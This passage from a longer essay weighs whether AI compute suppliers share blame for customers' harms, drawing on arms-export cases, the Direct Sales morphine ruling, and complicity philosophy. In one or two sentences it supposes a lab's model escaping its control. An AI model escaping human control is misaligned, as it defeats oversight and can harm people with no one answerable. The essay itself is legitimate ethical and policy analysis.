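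Huang also argued that China had already passed whatever threshold of compute was dangerous. Glover distinguishes cases with a sharp threshold from cases without one. In an election, an extra vote for a candidate who has already won changes nothing. In a power shortage, each heater left on makes the blackout a little longer, even if nobody notices. To show that such small contributions count, Glover imagines a hundred bandits who each steal one bean from each of a hundred villagers' bowls. No villager would miss a single bean, but together the bandits take everyone's lunch. Compute is more like electricity than votes, because more of it lets a lab train a better model and run more copies, and as Patel said, a million AI hackers are more dangerous than a thousand.

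The argument about market share has also fared badly. Just Security's *Selling AI Chips Won’t Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* compares a chip to a generator, which a customer can later swap for another make, and notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both moved most of their work off Nvidia's hardware without any political pressure. China's government does apply such pressure. By November 2026 it had restricted imports of the H200, and about 600,000 of these chips were sitting in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia, which had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in a single quarter, said it was no longer shipping them. It is hard to make customers dependent on a supplier when their government is determined to prevent it. These events give Huang some support on the other point, because Beijing evidently thinks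 China can manage without most of the chips. Chinese companies may disagree, since several of the largest had each obtained about 10,000 of them.

### How much a replaceable sale adds

A seller doesn't have to choose between "it makes all the difference" and "it makes none". Suppose that a supplier is considering an order for 100 units of compute and thinks there is a 90% chance that a rival would fill the whole order if it refused. The expected addition to the buyer's compute is

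100 × (1 − 0.9) = 10 units.

The sale has the same expected effect as selling 10 units to a buyer with no alternative. That effect may be trivial for an ordinary customer, but not for a buyer that might use the compute to attack hospitals. The supplier also earns its profit on all 100 units.

This assumes that the rival's chips are just as good. Patel put Huawei's 910C at between a third and a half of the H200's performance. If the replacement delivers half the compute, the sale adds 50 units in the likely case and 100 in the unlikely one:

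0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 100 = 55 units.

Huang's answer was that Chinese buyers use twice as many chips. If Huawei can supply them, the figure falls back to 10.

Now suppose that the replacement is just as good but arrives six months late. The sale gives the buyer 100 units of compute for four years, or 400 unit-years. If the supplier refuses, the buyer has a 90% chance of getting 100 units for three and a half years, or 350 unit-years, and a 10% chance of getting nothing. That averages 315 unit-years, so the sale adds 85. More than half of this, 45 unit-years, comes from the delay.

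A six-month delay can matter a great deal in AI, though it is worth much less if nobody uses the time. Anthropic estimated that other leading labs would match Mythos within six to eighteen months, Barry reports, and software companies needed that time to repair their products.

The 90% is the weak point in any such calculation, because the seller usually supplies the figure and has a strong incentive to round it up. Huang, for example, asked Patel to acknowledge that any additional sale is good for the American technology industry. That sounds more like the position of an unconditional seller than of a conditional one, who could say what evidence would make them stop.

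### When there are not enough chips

A government refused tear gas by one seller can usually buy it from another. In a shortage, a seller that turns down one buyer can also find another. "We have a shortage of GPUs," Huang told Patel. He said that Nvidia fills orders roughly on a first-come, first-served basis, though it may serve someone else first if a customer's data centre isn't ready, and that it never sells to the highest bidder.

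Suppose that during a shortage Nvidia refuses 100 units to a frontier lab that it considers reckless. The next customer in line takes them. The lab tries other suppliers, which also have queues, and gets 30 units that would have gone to somebody else. The world has as much compute as if Nvidia had sold to the lab, but the lab has 70 fewer units and other customers have 70 more. A refusal changes who makes the sale when sellers are easy to replace, but in a shortage buyers are easy to replace, so it changes who gets the goods. The supplier therefore cannot say that the lab would have had the chips anyway.

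A chip supplier could make a better argument instead, that someone else would have *bought* the chips anyway. If the next customer is an equally reckless lab, refusing achieves little. If it is a more careful lab or a drug company, refusing probably reduces the danger, and if it is a worse lab, refusing increases it. The supplier has to compare the two customers, which is harder than judging one. But unlike an arms company, which loses the sale when it turns down a tyrant, a chip company with a long queue can sell the same chips to the next customer at the same price, so it can't claim that refusing is expensive.

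Serving customers in order treats a lab that cannot control what it is building exactly like a careful one, even though it may look like a way to avoid choosing whom to supply. Huang defends not picking winners on grounds of humility. Nvidia began as one of about sixty graphics companies, and he thinks anyone ranking them would have put it last. This is a good reason not to guess which lab will succeed commercially, but a weaker reason to ignore evidence that a lab cannot control its work.

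Nvidia also supports some of its customers as well as filling their orders. Huang said that CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia's chips, would not exist without Nvidia's support. He also said that Nvidia prefers to do things nobody else would do, and gave this as a reason not to become a large cloud provider itself, since plenty of others already were. Nvidia will find it awkward to argue that its sales make no difference when it takes pride in being irreplaceable.

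A single supplier's power still has limits. Google and Amazon make their own accelerators, and Anthropic already relies on them heavily, so a large lab might lose less than 70 units in 100. Unsold chips also don't always move quickly to a new owner, as the stockpile in Hong Kong shows. Huang also expects no bottleneck in chip production to last more than two or three years. Once supply catches up, a lab that one supplier turns away can order from another, and the first supplier will be in much the same position as an exporter of tear gas.

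## The defence that the customer is legitimate

A supplier that cannot claim its sale made no difference can still say that it sold to a respectable customer. According to this legitimate-customer defence, a seller is not responsible for what a lawful, recognised customer does with the goods. The full argument has four premises:

1. The customer is lawful and recognised, such as a government or a registered company.
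2. The goods have proper uses.
3. If the customer misuses them, that is the customer's own free choice, and it breaks the chain of responsibility leading back to the seller.
4. The seller is badly placed to judge what the customer will do.

Ordinary trade relies on this reasoning. A hardware shop could not stay open if its owner had to answer for whatever customers did with their hammers. But the owner could hardly use the defence after selling a hammer to a man who was shouting that he meant to kill his neighbour.

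### The sovereign client

Arms companies add that their customers are sovereign states, and that nobody can expect a company to investigate a government. Geneva Academy's *The Arms Trade and International Law* reports that participants in a December 2025 seminar called this the "sovereign client" objection. E-International Relations' *(Dis)Arming the Responsibility of Western Arms Producers* describes how arms makers claim the moral standing of the governments they serve, then say they are "just a business" when critics catch them breaking society's norms.

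The objection has some merit. An elected government, unlike the directors of an arms company, answers to its voters for how its army fights. A company that armed only the governments it approved of would be conducting its own foreign policy on a small scale.

But sovereignty protects a state from interference, and a company that declines an order isn't interfering with anyone. Recognition isn't evidence of good conduct either, since the states that bombed Yemen all had recognised governments. In 1946 a British military court convicted two executives of a German pesticide firm who had supplied Zyklon B to the SS knowing that the SS was killing prisoners with it. The SS ran the concentration camps for the German state, and the firm also sold Zyklon B for a proper use, killing lice.

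The industry's own practice also casts doubt on the claim that companies cannot investigate their customers. Geneva Academy reports that arms companies have shown some willingness to check their suppliers, for example for forced labour in the sourcing of raw materials, but staunchly resist examining what customers do with the finished product. Companies that can trace raw materials to their source can also check their customers' conduct, for example by reading UN reports on their air strikes.

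The remaining worry is that private companies would overrule accountable governments. This worry is strongest when the buyer is the company's own elected government, and weak when the buyer is a foreign autocracy. A compute supplier cannot use it to justify supplying a frontier lab, because the lab is not an elected government.

### What makes a supplier complicit

Testing the other premises requires an account of what makes a seller responsible for a customer's wrong. Chiara Lepora, of Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin developed a detailed one in a 2013 book. Their later summary, *On complicity and compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2017), defines complicity as a secondary contribution to a wrong that somebody else commits, where the contribution causes or could have caused part of that wrong. Bank robbers who carry out a raid together are not complicit in this sense,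 because they are joint wrongdoers and each bears full responsibility. Someone who pardons the robbers years later may not be complicit either, because the pardon did nothing to bring about the robbery.

A person is responsible for complicity under two conditions, as Katz (2023), in *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*, explains. The person must act voluntarily in a way that contributes to the wrong. The person must also have known, or had good reason to know, that the other party was doing or planning wrong and that the act would contribute to it. Wanting the wrong to happen is not one of the conditions, although it makes matters worse. A summary of the book, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, expresses the whole account as a formula:

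blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility here depends on how freely the helper acted and how much the helper knew. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint has zero responsibility and therefore zero blame. An arms exporter who only wants the money shares no purpose with a murderous customer, so the second half of the formula is zero. The first half remains, and it can be large if the wrong is terrible. Nobody can measure these quantities, but the formula shows why "we never wanted this to happen" is not a complete answer.

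The size of a contribution depends partly on how essential it was. Someone who smuggles a rifle past security to an assassin makes an essential contribution, because the murder could not easily have happened otherwise. A backup assassin who never fires makes only a potentially essential contribution, because the first assassin might have missed. How close the contribution was to the wrong also matters, as does whether the helper could reverse it.

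Philosophers disagree about whether someone can be complicit in a wrong by giving help that turns out to be unnecessary. Katz imagines ten thousand strangers who each throw a rock at a man when ten rocks would have killed him. No single rock makes a difference, but Katz counts every thrower as a contributor, partly because any one of the rocks might have been the tenth to hit. Gardner argues in *Complicity and causality* (2007) that nobody can be complicit in a wrong without making some difference to it. An arms seller with a rival ready to fill the order could still be complicit on Katz's view, but on Gardner's only if the sale made some difference, such as a lower price or an earlier delivery.

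Katz also sees a problem for Lepora and Goodin. If blame shrinks in proportion to the contribution, a shopper who buys one dress made by slaves from a huge retailer has done almost nothing wrong. Katz replies that knowingly contributing, when one could reasonably avoid it, also shows disregard for the victims. That seems right, but Katz admits that such disregard is closer to an offence than to a clear wrong. The wrong is much easier to establish when the contribution is large, as when the only knife shop in town sells to a man who is plainly about to go on a stabbing spree.

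Bazargan-Forward (2017), in *Complicity*, offers a different explanation. Hundreds of criminals send small donations to a fund for hiring an assassin, and the total far exceeds the assassin's fee, so no single donation was necessary. Yet the donors seem guilty of more than wasting their money. In Bazargan-Forward's view, they are liable because the killer acts on their behalf. This would rarely implicate a supplier, because customers do not normally act on a seller's behalf, though an investor who pays a lab to build a particular model comes closer. These disputes are far from settled. According to the abstract of *Making Sense of Complicity*, a 2026 survey listed on PhilPeople, philosophers can more easily settle which cases count as complicity than explain why they do.

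### Whether the customer's choice breaks the chain

The legitimate-customer defence depends most on the claim that a supplier is not responsible for what a customer freely chooses to do. This claim has a respectable history in English and American criminal law. The legal scholar Glanville Williams described the rule that a sane adult who commits a crime, fully informed and under no pressure, is responsible for it in place of whoever set events in motion. Sanford Kadish, another legal scholar, explained that one person can influence another's voluntary act but cannot cause it, because the other could always have chosen differently.

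Bazargan-Forward tests this with two hypothetical murders. In one, I ask a friend to kill my enemy, and I estimate a 60% chance that the friend will do it. In the other, I build a machine that has a 60% chance of killing my enemy. Both attempts succeed. It is hard to see why I should be less responsible for the death when I used a person instead of a machine.

Blomberg (2023), in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, reaches the same conclusion about a case that involves no request. A man who wants an enemy dead tells a violent robber, truthfully, that this enemy murdered the robber's beloved. He expects the robber to take revenge, and the robber freely does so. Blomberg thinks the informer is as much to blame as if he had shot the enemy himself. Both men can be fully to blame for the same killing. People resist this conclusion when they think of blame as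 a fixed amount, so that more blame for the robber leaves less for the informer.

Neither example is much like a sale, because the person who starts the chain wants somebody to die. Blomberg finds it plausible that someone who is merely reckless or negligent can also be responsible for another person's wrong, though less than fully to blame. He also accepts that Williams's rule may be sensible policy for courts, which cannot easily find out what the informer foresaw.

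The customer's choice often reduces the seller's responsibility but does not cancel it. A seller can usually predict what a machine will do better than what a customer will do. According to Katz, Lepora and Goodin also hold that a contribution shrinks with each further choice or chance event between it and the wrong. For example, a factory that sells steel to a gunmaker is further from a murder than a dealer who hands over the loaded gun.

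### Sugar and morphine

American courts have had to decide how much a seller must know or want before it shares the guilt for a customer's crime. In 1938 the judge Learned Hand held that an accomplice must want the crime to succeed. Other lawyers think that knowing about the crime is enough. In two cases decided less than three years apart, courts reached opposite conclusions about whether suppliers had joined a conspiracy.

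The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Falcone* (1940) concerned twenty-two illegal stills around Utica, New York. A jury had convicted five distributors of sugar, yeast and cans of conspiring with the distillers. Some of them probably knew where their goods were going. One, a grocer named Alberico, had refused a distiller credit, telling him, "I could not trust you, because your business is too risky."

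The Court nevertheless agreed with an appeal court that the five were not conspirators. A conspiracy is an agreement, and the evidence did not show that the sellers knew the distillers had made one. Evidence about the volume of sales was too vague to prove it. The ruling was narrow because prosecutors had not charged the sellers with aiding illegal distilling and had conceded that there was no agreement between seller and buyer. The Court therefore did not decide that a seller may knowingly supply a criminal.

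Direct Sales, a mail-order drug wholesaler in Buffalo, tried to use the ruling that way. For years it had supplied morphine to John Tate, a registered doctor in a South Carolina town of about 2,000 people, who passed it on to addicts and dealers. An ordinary doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. Between November 1937 and January 1940, Tate bought 79,000 half-grain tablets, more than 170 times as much morphine as an ordinary doctor would have needed over that period.

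The company had encouraged this trade. Many competitors listed morphine in lots of no more than 100 tablets, while Direct Sales offered lots of up to 5,000 and discounts of 50%. When a federal narcotics agent complained in 1936 that its drugs were reaching illegal markets, its officers replied that they sold only to registered buyers on official order forms and had no way of knowing what happened next. The company stopped listing the largest lots after the warning but kept supplying Tate. In 1939, when he ordered 1,000 strong tablets and 100 weaker ones on a single form, it shipped the 1,000, told him to reorder the rest separately, and attached a red sticker that recommended buying ahead to get the discounts.

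In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the company's conviction for conspiring with Tate, a village doctor who bought its morphine. The Court compared morphine with sugar. Anyone may buy sugar, so a large order proves little. The law restricted morphine because it was dangerous, and its lawful market was small, so a huge order from a village doctor could hardly be innocent. Discounts and advertising for morphine, unlike those for sugar, mostly create addicts rather than lawful customers. The Court concluded from the restricted goods, abnormal volume and active promotion together that the company knew what Tate was doing and meant to help. It also found that the company had a "stake in the venture", because it knew that the profits could come only from his crimes.

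The company's defence contained all four premises. Tate was a registered doctor, morphine has medical uses, he decided whom to supply, and the company never met him. Direct Sales treated Tate's official forms much as an arms exporter treats a government licence, but they did not protect the company either. The U.S. Supreme Court pointed out that if the forms gave immunity, a wholesaler could openly agree to supply a drug dealer, as long as the dealer filled them in.

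The Court still allowed that occasional sales to a known wrongdoer might not amount to conspiracy, and that even a continuing supply might not if the seller knew of the crimes but did nothing to encourage them. Under Lepora and Goodin's stricter account, a sugar merchant who knowingly supplied the stills would be complicit, but would not deserve much blame because the wrong was mostly making untaxed liquor.

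### Purpose and knowledge in international crimes

The Rome Statute is the treaty that created the International Criminal Court to try war crimes, genocide and other grave crimes. The court tries individuals, so a prosecutor could charge an arms company's executives but not the company. The executives' help must have contributed substantially to the crime, though it need not have been essential. They must also have known that the crime would follow "in the ordinary course of events". Geneva Academy explains this as being aware that crimes are a likely result of the transfer, not merely a possible one.

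The treaty's provision on aiding a crime also requires the helper to act "for the purpose of facilitating" it. An executive could reply that the purpose was profit, and lawyers dispute how much more than knowledge the provision requires. A separate provision covers people who intentionally contribute to a crime by a group with a common purpose, and for them knowing the group's intention is enough.

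| Standard | Help | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Lepora and Goodin's moral account | A contribution that causes, or could have caused, part of the wrong | Knew or should have known |
| US conspiracy law in *Direct Sales* | An agreement, which may be unspoken, and an act to carry it out | Knowledge and an intention to further the crime |
| Rome Statute, aiding a crime | A substantial contribution | Knowledge, and the purpose of facilitating the crime |

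Another obstacle is that prosecutors often demand a direct link between the accused supplier and a particular weapon, such as bomb fragments from the site of a strike. AI chips won't leave such evidence at the site, but a cloud provider's records might show which customer used which machines, and when. The Rome Statute is of little use, however, when the customer is a domestic lab that accidentally loses control of a model, because the lab has not committed genocide or a war crime.

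### A lawful lab with a public purpose

A frontier lab is a lawful company, and accelerators have plenty of proper uses. Both premises hold, but so did their equivalents for Direct Sales. They entitle a supplier to trust the customer at first, but not to ignore what it later learns.

The warning signs from *Direct Sales* apply well to the adversary case because the buyer is hiding something. An accelerator that needs a licence for China is more like morphine than sugar, because its sale is restricted. A small reseller that orders far more chips than its local customers could use closely resembles Dr Tate, and a sales manager who offers it a discount for ordering even more contributes to the problem.

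A domestic lab doesn't hide its purpose, and it orders enormous amounts of compute because training frontier models requires it. Anyone in the United States may buy the chips, so legally they resemble an ordinary good like sugar. Suppliers do promote this use and invest in it. Nvidia and Microsoft, for example, planned to invest in Anthropic. But the lab's business is lawful, so the supplier isn't joining a crime. The investment still matters morally, because a company that finances a lab can hardly claim to have no interest in what happens to the goods.

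A supplier is also complicit only if its customer does something wrong, and training a powerful model may not be wrong. If a lab takes proper care and disaster follows anyway, the supplier has contributed to a tragedy but not to wrongdoing. If the lab runs a serious risk without proper care, it acts wrongly even if nobody is hurt, and a supplier that knew about the carelessness would be complicit. The supplier's complicity therefore depends on how the lab behaves, which cannot be inferred from the lab's legal status.

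The possibility that a lab's work could end in disaster doesn't by itself make it wrong to supply the lab. Katz notes that lighting a gas oven creates a tiny risk of killing somebody, yet nobody thinks it wrong to cook dinner. A supplier needs some reason to believe that the lab's work is more dangerous than cooking and that its precautions are inadequate.

The lab's free choice excuses the supplier less than a customer's choice usually does, because the supplier sold the compute specifically for training models. If a terrorist later misuses a model to make a weapon, another person's choice comes between the sale and the harm, and the supplier's contribution is smaller. But if the model itself escapes the lab's control, there may be no later wrongdoer to blame.

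The strongest remaining premise is that suppliers are badly placed to judge whether a customer's model is safe. Specialists disagree about this, and a chip supplier is unlikely to settle the question. The excuse is less convincing from Google, which supplies compute to Anthropic and also trains its own frontier models. Other suppliers can read the risks that labs disclose, and they need no special expertise to notice when a lab ignores its own safety rules. Direct Sales could plead ignorance with some plausibility until the narcotics agent visited in 1936. A compute supplier would lose the same excuse if a credible evaluator warned it that a customer was training a model the customer could not control.

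## Whether a government licence relieves the seller

A supplier that cannot easily judge its customer may say that a government has already done so. Arms manufacturers often use this licence defence, which holds that government approval of a sale relieves the seller of responsibility for its effects. It is a better defence than the customer's good standing, because officials have looked at the particular sale and could have refused it.

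### The case for relying on the government

Suppose a manufacturer of armoured vehicles receives an order from a country that is fighting rebels. Soldiers might use the vehicles to patrol a dangerous road or to drive people out of their villages. The manufacturer has to rely on public information, but its government has an embassy in the capital and intelligence reports that it cannot share. If officials with access to those sources approve the sale, the manufacturer has good evidence that the risk is acceptable.

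The government also has a better right to decide than the seller, because arming a foreign army is an act of foreign policy and ministers answer to voters for it. *Human rights due diligence in the global defence industry* (Verbrugge, Verbruggen and Merket, 2025) describes many arms sales as "grey zones". A buying government that says it is fighting terrorists may be telling the truth, and people disagree about how much force it may use. A company's board has no special right to settle that disagreement.

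These points support a division of moral labour, in which officials weigh the danger to civilians while companies answer the officials' questions honestly and obey their decision. *Human Rights Due Diligence Within the Arms Industry* (Baydas, 2025) reports that companies also give two practical reasons: they say that they lack the information to investigate their customers, and that a company that did so voluntarily would be at a disadvantage against rivals that didn't.

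A pharmacist relies on the drug regulator in much the same way, and nobody expects her to repeat the clinical trials. She can rely on the regulator because it checks whether the drug is safe, gains nothing by approving it and can withdraw it if patients fall ill. If she learned that officials had approved a drug to save jobs at the factory, or if her own customers began to collapse, the approval would no longer justify selling it. The licence defence therefore depends on how governments issue licences and on what the seller knows.

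### A separate responsibility

Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council unanimously endorsed in 2011, companies are responsible for respecting human rights whatever their governments do. A company that causes or contributes to harm should stop and help to put it right. If its products are only linked to the harm through a customer, it should use its influence over that customer but has no strict obligation to compensate the victims, so arms manufacturers have an interest in describing their role this way.

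Companies are supposed to carry out human rights due diligence, which includes checking whether their precautions worked and reporting the results publicly. They should make these checks more thorough if they supply a country at war.

In 2022 the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights told arms companies to do this "in all cases, regardless of export licence decisions by States". It noted that the pharmaceutical industry, which also needs licences, has already accepted a responsibility separate from the regulator's. So even in medicine, the manufacturer cannot rely on the regulator as completely as the pharmacist does.

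The Guiding Principles are not binding law, and a company could think them mistaken. The European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights (ECCHR), a legal organisation in Berlin, makes a simpler argument in *made in europe bombed in yemen* that a licence allows a company to export but does not oblige it to. A company that turns down a licensed order has disobeyed nobody, so respect for elected government cannot by itself justify the sale. The argument is weaker when the government actively wants the weapons delivered, for example to an ally under attack. Refusing would then frustrate government policy, and the company would need a stronger reason to refuse.

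Sellers also sometimes know more than the state. Mieszkowska points out in *The Misplaced Exceptionality of the Arms Industry* that firearms exporters already check buyers for money laundering and sanctions, while the licensing state may not have an embassy in the buyer's country. A long-term licence can also go out of date before the company ships the goods. In one of her examples, the Brazilian manufacturer Taurus had its government's authorisation to send pistols to Djibouti, and the pistols then went on to Yemen. The paperwork covered 80,000 pistols for armed forces of about 25,500 people, including reservists. That is roughly three pistols per person, which anyone could recognise as odd without secret intelligence.

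A licence does even less to relieve the seller of responsibility if the seller misled the officials who issued it. Sig Sauer, a German gunmaker, exported more than 38,000 pistols to its American subsidiary, which sent them on to Colombia although the German licence forbade this. Unlike the officials, the executives knew that the pistols would not stay in the United States.

### What arms companies say and do

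Mieszkowska found that only two of the fifteen largest firearms manufacturers had a public human rights policy. One is the American company Ruger, whose policy does not acknowledge that its guns might harm anyone. The policy describes protecting people's rights as "the primary responsibility of local governments". This goes further than the licence defence, because it leaves foreign civilians to rely on the government buying the guns.

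According to Verbrugge and colleagues, larger defence companies usually have policies that mention human rights, but when researchers asked about particular sales, companies often replied that they had obeyed the law. Their customer checks concentrate on brokers, hidden owners and sanctions lists. Alwishewa (2025) reports in *At the Crossroads of Business, Human Rights and Security* that many large manufacturers have extensive procedures against diversion, which can bring financial penalties and damage a company's reputation. References to the Guiding Principles remain rare, and progress has stalled since the UN Working Group issued its advice in 2022. Companies evidently can investigate buyers when the law punishes them for not doing so.

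A few companies go beyond what their governments require. Kongsberg, a Norwegian manufacturer, says it assesses the human rights effects of its business independently of export controls. After German courts convicted some of its former executives over illegal sales to Mexico, Heckler & Koch decided to export only to EU and NATO countries and others it considers equivalent. In 2022 it had its best financial year ever. Mieszkowska takes this as a sign that responsible selling may be good for business, though Russia's invasion of Ukraine that year also gave European armies a reason to buy more rifles.

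In February 2024 the Japanese trading conglomerate Itochu ended an agreement with the Israeli arms company Elbit Systems, citing an order of the International Court of Justice in South Africa's genocide case against Israel. Baydas notes that Itochu had made the agreement at the request of Japan's defence ministry. It is a small example, since Itochu has many other businesses, but it shows that a company can end an arms deal its government asked for.

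### Governments with a stake in the sale

A regulator's approval is weaker evidence that a product is safe when the regulator gains from approving it. The UN Working Group lists several ways governments gain from arms exports. Governments depend on the same companies to equip their own forces, so they want those companies to prosper. Senior defence officials often move to well-paid jobs in the industry. Arms factories employ lawmakers' constituents, and a large sale can strengthen an alliance or keep a rival supplier out.

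None of this proves that a particular licence is wrong, but courts do little to correct the ones that are. A French appeal court held that it could not review licensing decisions because they were part of foreign policy. Dutch and Spanish courts refused to hear campaigners' challenges because the licences did not affect the campaigners directly. Courts elsewhere in Europe have sometimes annulled or suspended licences, usually after years of litigation by campaigners.

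An Italian case shows unusually clearly how officials decide. Early on October 8, 2016, an airstrike hit a house in the Yemeni village of Deir Al-Hajari and killed a family of six, including a pregnant woman and her four children. The rubble contained a suspension lug, the metal part that attaches a bomb to an aircraft. Its markings led to RWM Italia, a subsidiary of the German arms company Rheinmetall. Italian prosecutors later confirmed that the lug came from a batch the company had shipped to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates between April and November 2015. ECCHR's *European responsibility for war crimes in Yemen* (2023) describes what happened next.

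In April 2018 ECCHR and its partners filed a criminal complaint against RWM Italia's managers and officials at Italy's export authority. The prosecutor investigated only whether anyone had abused their office, and asked in 2019 to drop the case because the exports served the national economy. In 2016 officials had told the foreign ministry that a licence for Saudi Arabia would let RWM Italia double its turnover. A judge in Rome rejected the prosecutor's argument in 2021, ruling that protecting jobs could not justify deliberately breaking the rules on arms exports.

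The court nevertheless closed the case in March 2023. It found that the officials had violated the Arms Trade Treaty by issuing the licences, and that they certainly knew Saudi Arabia might use the bombs against civilians. But it saw no way to prove that they had meant to enrich the company or harm the victims.

So the government's approval was itself unlawful, and RWM Italia could hardly cite it as proof that the sales were acceptable. The danger was also public, which would weaken any claim that the company had trusted the officials in good faith. In July 2015, while the batch was still being shipped, the European Parliament condemned coalition airstrikes that had killed civilians. *Arms Exports and the Right to Life* (Baldi, 2026), which draws on the investigation files, faults both the Italian state and the company.

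No court has tested the company's defence, because the prosecutor set aside the allegations of murder and injury without giving reasons. The victims applied to the European Court of Human Rights in July 2023, and their application was still pending in May 2026. The case is against Italy, so a victory would not settle what RWM Italia owed them.

### Complaints in Paris and The Hague

In June 2022 ECCHR, the Yemeni group Mwatana and the French group Sherpa filed a criminal complaint in Paris against Dassault Aviation, Thales and MBDA France. They allege that the companies became complicit in war crimes by supplying aircraft, targeting equipment, missiles and technical support to the coalition. According to ECCHR's *Aiding and abetting war crimes in Yemen*, France delivered more than €8 billion of military equipment and services to Saudi Arabia and the Emirates between 2015 and 2020. This complaint,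 too, was still pending in May 2026.

ECCHR and its partners had first gone to the International Criminal Court. In December 2019 they sent its prosecutor 350 pages on 26 airstrikes and asked for an investigation of executives and officials from five European countries. The companies included Airbus, BAE Systems, Dassault, Leonardo and Rheinmetall. In April 2026 the prosecutor's office declined. It gave no legal reasons, which ECCHR criticises in *ICC rejects request to open examination into complicity of Rheinmetall* (2026), so it is unclear whether the licences affected the decision. The prosecutor may have doubted that anyone could prove the executives' purpose.

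Licences have protected arms exporters very well from prison. Verbrugge and colleagues knew of no case in which a court had convicted an exporter over a licensed sale, unless the exporter had misused the licence or obtained it by fraud. This record is weaker evidence about sellers' moral duties than it looks, because national prosecutors work for the same state that approved the sale, and a trial of the company would also expose the officials' decision.

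Companies may find civil claims harder to answer. Boursorama's *MBDA assigné en justice pour défaut de "vigilance" quant à Gaza* (2026) reports that MBDA learned in November 2026 that it faced a lawsuit in France over parts that the claimants say were used to bomb Gaza. According to La Lettre's *Après TotalEnergies, MBDA poursuivi en justice pour manquement à son devoir* (2026), the law firm Cogeres and the association Actionnaires pour le climat brought the suit shortly after a court ruled against TotalEnergies under the same law. That law, the duty of vigilance, requires large companies to identify and prevent serious harm to people from their activities. The court can therefore ask what MBDA itself did to check, and it is not obvious that the government's own check is an answer, though arms companies maintain that it is.

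The EU's 2024 directive on corporate due diligence gives some support to the view that a licence relieves the seller. It does not cover the distribution of weapons or dual-use goods once a state has authorised their export. Governments added this exemption late in the negotiations. They also issue the licences, so they were partly endorsing their own decisions.

### When the government takes a share

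In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell certain AI chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. The main Nvidia chip was the H20, which the company had designed to stay within earlier export limits. The administration had moved to restrict it only that April. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) recounts that Trump said he had made the deal with Nvidia's Jensen Huang in a White House meeting.

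Under these terms, the government would collect $150 million on $1 billion of sales if it allowed them, and nothing if it refused. Every government gains something from exports, because exporters pay taxes and employ voters, so if any gain disqualified a government, no licence could relieve a seller of responsibility. The 15% payment is worse than these ordinary gains because it was a condition of the permission. People accept that builders' taxes help to pay a building inspector's salary, but they would not trust an inspector who received a share of the rent from each building that passed.

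Chatham House argues that the chip sales should have been either banned or allowed without restriction. The levy did not make the chips any safer, and if they were safe enough to sell, there was no security reason to restrict them. Taxing a dangerous product can be justified when the money can repair the damage, as when cigarette taxes pay for treating smokers. It is hard to see how the Treasury could use $150 million to undo any military advantage the chips gave China.

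The sales may still have been harmless. Chatham House itself thought the chips were unlikely to change much for Chinese AI, and Nvidia could reasonably have defended the sales on that basis. But that defence is about the chips, and it would have to hold without the licence. The administration may have kept its authority to decide what leaves the country, but it gave up the independence that made its approval worth citing as evidence. Nvidia also cannot say that it simply accepted an independent judgement, because its chief executive helped to negotiate the terms.

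In January 2026, Washington introduced case-by-case review for the more powerful H200. This is better evidence than a general bargain, because officials at least have to consider each buyer. But the chip hadn't changed since December, when officials still presumed they would refuse. The government may have changed its policy because Chinese chips had improved or because it wanted better trade relations, and a supplier can't tell which from the licence.

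Even when officials review a licence carefully, it covers only the dangers they considered. The United States restricts chip sales to China mainly to avoid strengthening the Chinese military. An official could correctly conclude that a Chinese frontier lab has no military ties and approve its order without asking whether the lab can control the models it trains. The licence would then be good evidence that the lab has no military ties, but almost no evidence that it can control its models.

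### Sales that nobody reviews

A cloud provider that rents capacity to a domestic lab has no licence to cite. It can say only that the sale is legal.

There is a good argument that a government licence should be enough to relieve the seller of responsibility. Companies need to know in advance what they may do, and they can't if critics hold them responsible for lawful sales by standards nobody has agreed on. Legislators can hold hearings, listen to the people affected and weigh AI's medical benefits against the danger of a catastrophe. If they have left frontier training legal, a supplier that refuses to support it imposes its own opinion on everyone else.

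But a licence is a decision about a particular sale, while the absence of a law may not reflect any decision. Legislators may have considered the risk and accepted it, but they may also have failed to agree or been waiting for more evidence. A supplier could rely on the absence of a law only if it had some reason to think legislators had considered the question. A supplier that had lobbied against a safety law could hardly treat its absence as the public's settled view.

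The law also permits some acts that are wrong. In many places you may legally lend your car to a friend who hasn't slept for two days. If he falls asleep at the wheel and kills a cyclist, saying that you broke no law won't be much of an excuse, because you could see how tired he was.

Legality still matters. It protects the supplier from punishment, and it spares the supplier from having to prove a lab safe before doing ordinary business with it. If a legislature set a safety standard for frontier labs and a competent, independent inspector certified that a lab met it, a supplier could rely on the certificate much as a pharmacist relies on a drug regulator. Without such a standard and certification, the supplier has to judge for itself whether a lab appears unsafe.

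The Guiding Principles apply to companies of every size and industry, including compute suppliers, whether or not a sale crosses a border. Suppliers can also follow examples from their own industry. Verbrugge and colleagues found that technology companies such as Ericsson and Hewlett Packard Enterprise were ahead of arms manufacturers in examining how customers use their products and in writing human rights into the sales process. Those methods suit harms that have happened before, such as a police force using network equipment to spy on dissidents. A supplier would have to adapt them to a lab whose worst possible accident has never happened, and do so without a licensing officer to share the work.

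## The risk tests in arms export law

A licensing officer has to answer a set of legal questions before approving an arms sale. The Arms Trade Treaty (ATT) contains one set, and the European Union and the United Kingdom have their own. Suppose a country under invasion orders 50,000 artillery shells. It clearly needs them, but its army has shelled civilian neighbourhoods before. Whether the sale may go ahead depends on which test the officer applies and on the meaning of a few disputed words.

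### Sales the treaty forbids

The officer begins with Article 6 of the treaty, which forbids a state to authorise a sale that would break a UN arms embargo or another treaty it has joined. It also forbids a sale if the state has "knowledge at the time of authorization" that the arms would be used to commit genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes, including attacks on civilians. An officer who knows that the army will use the shells this way must refuse the sale, regardless of the invasion.

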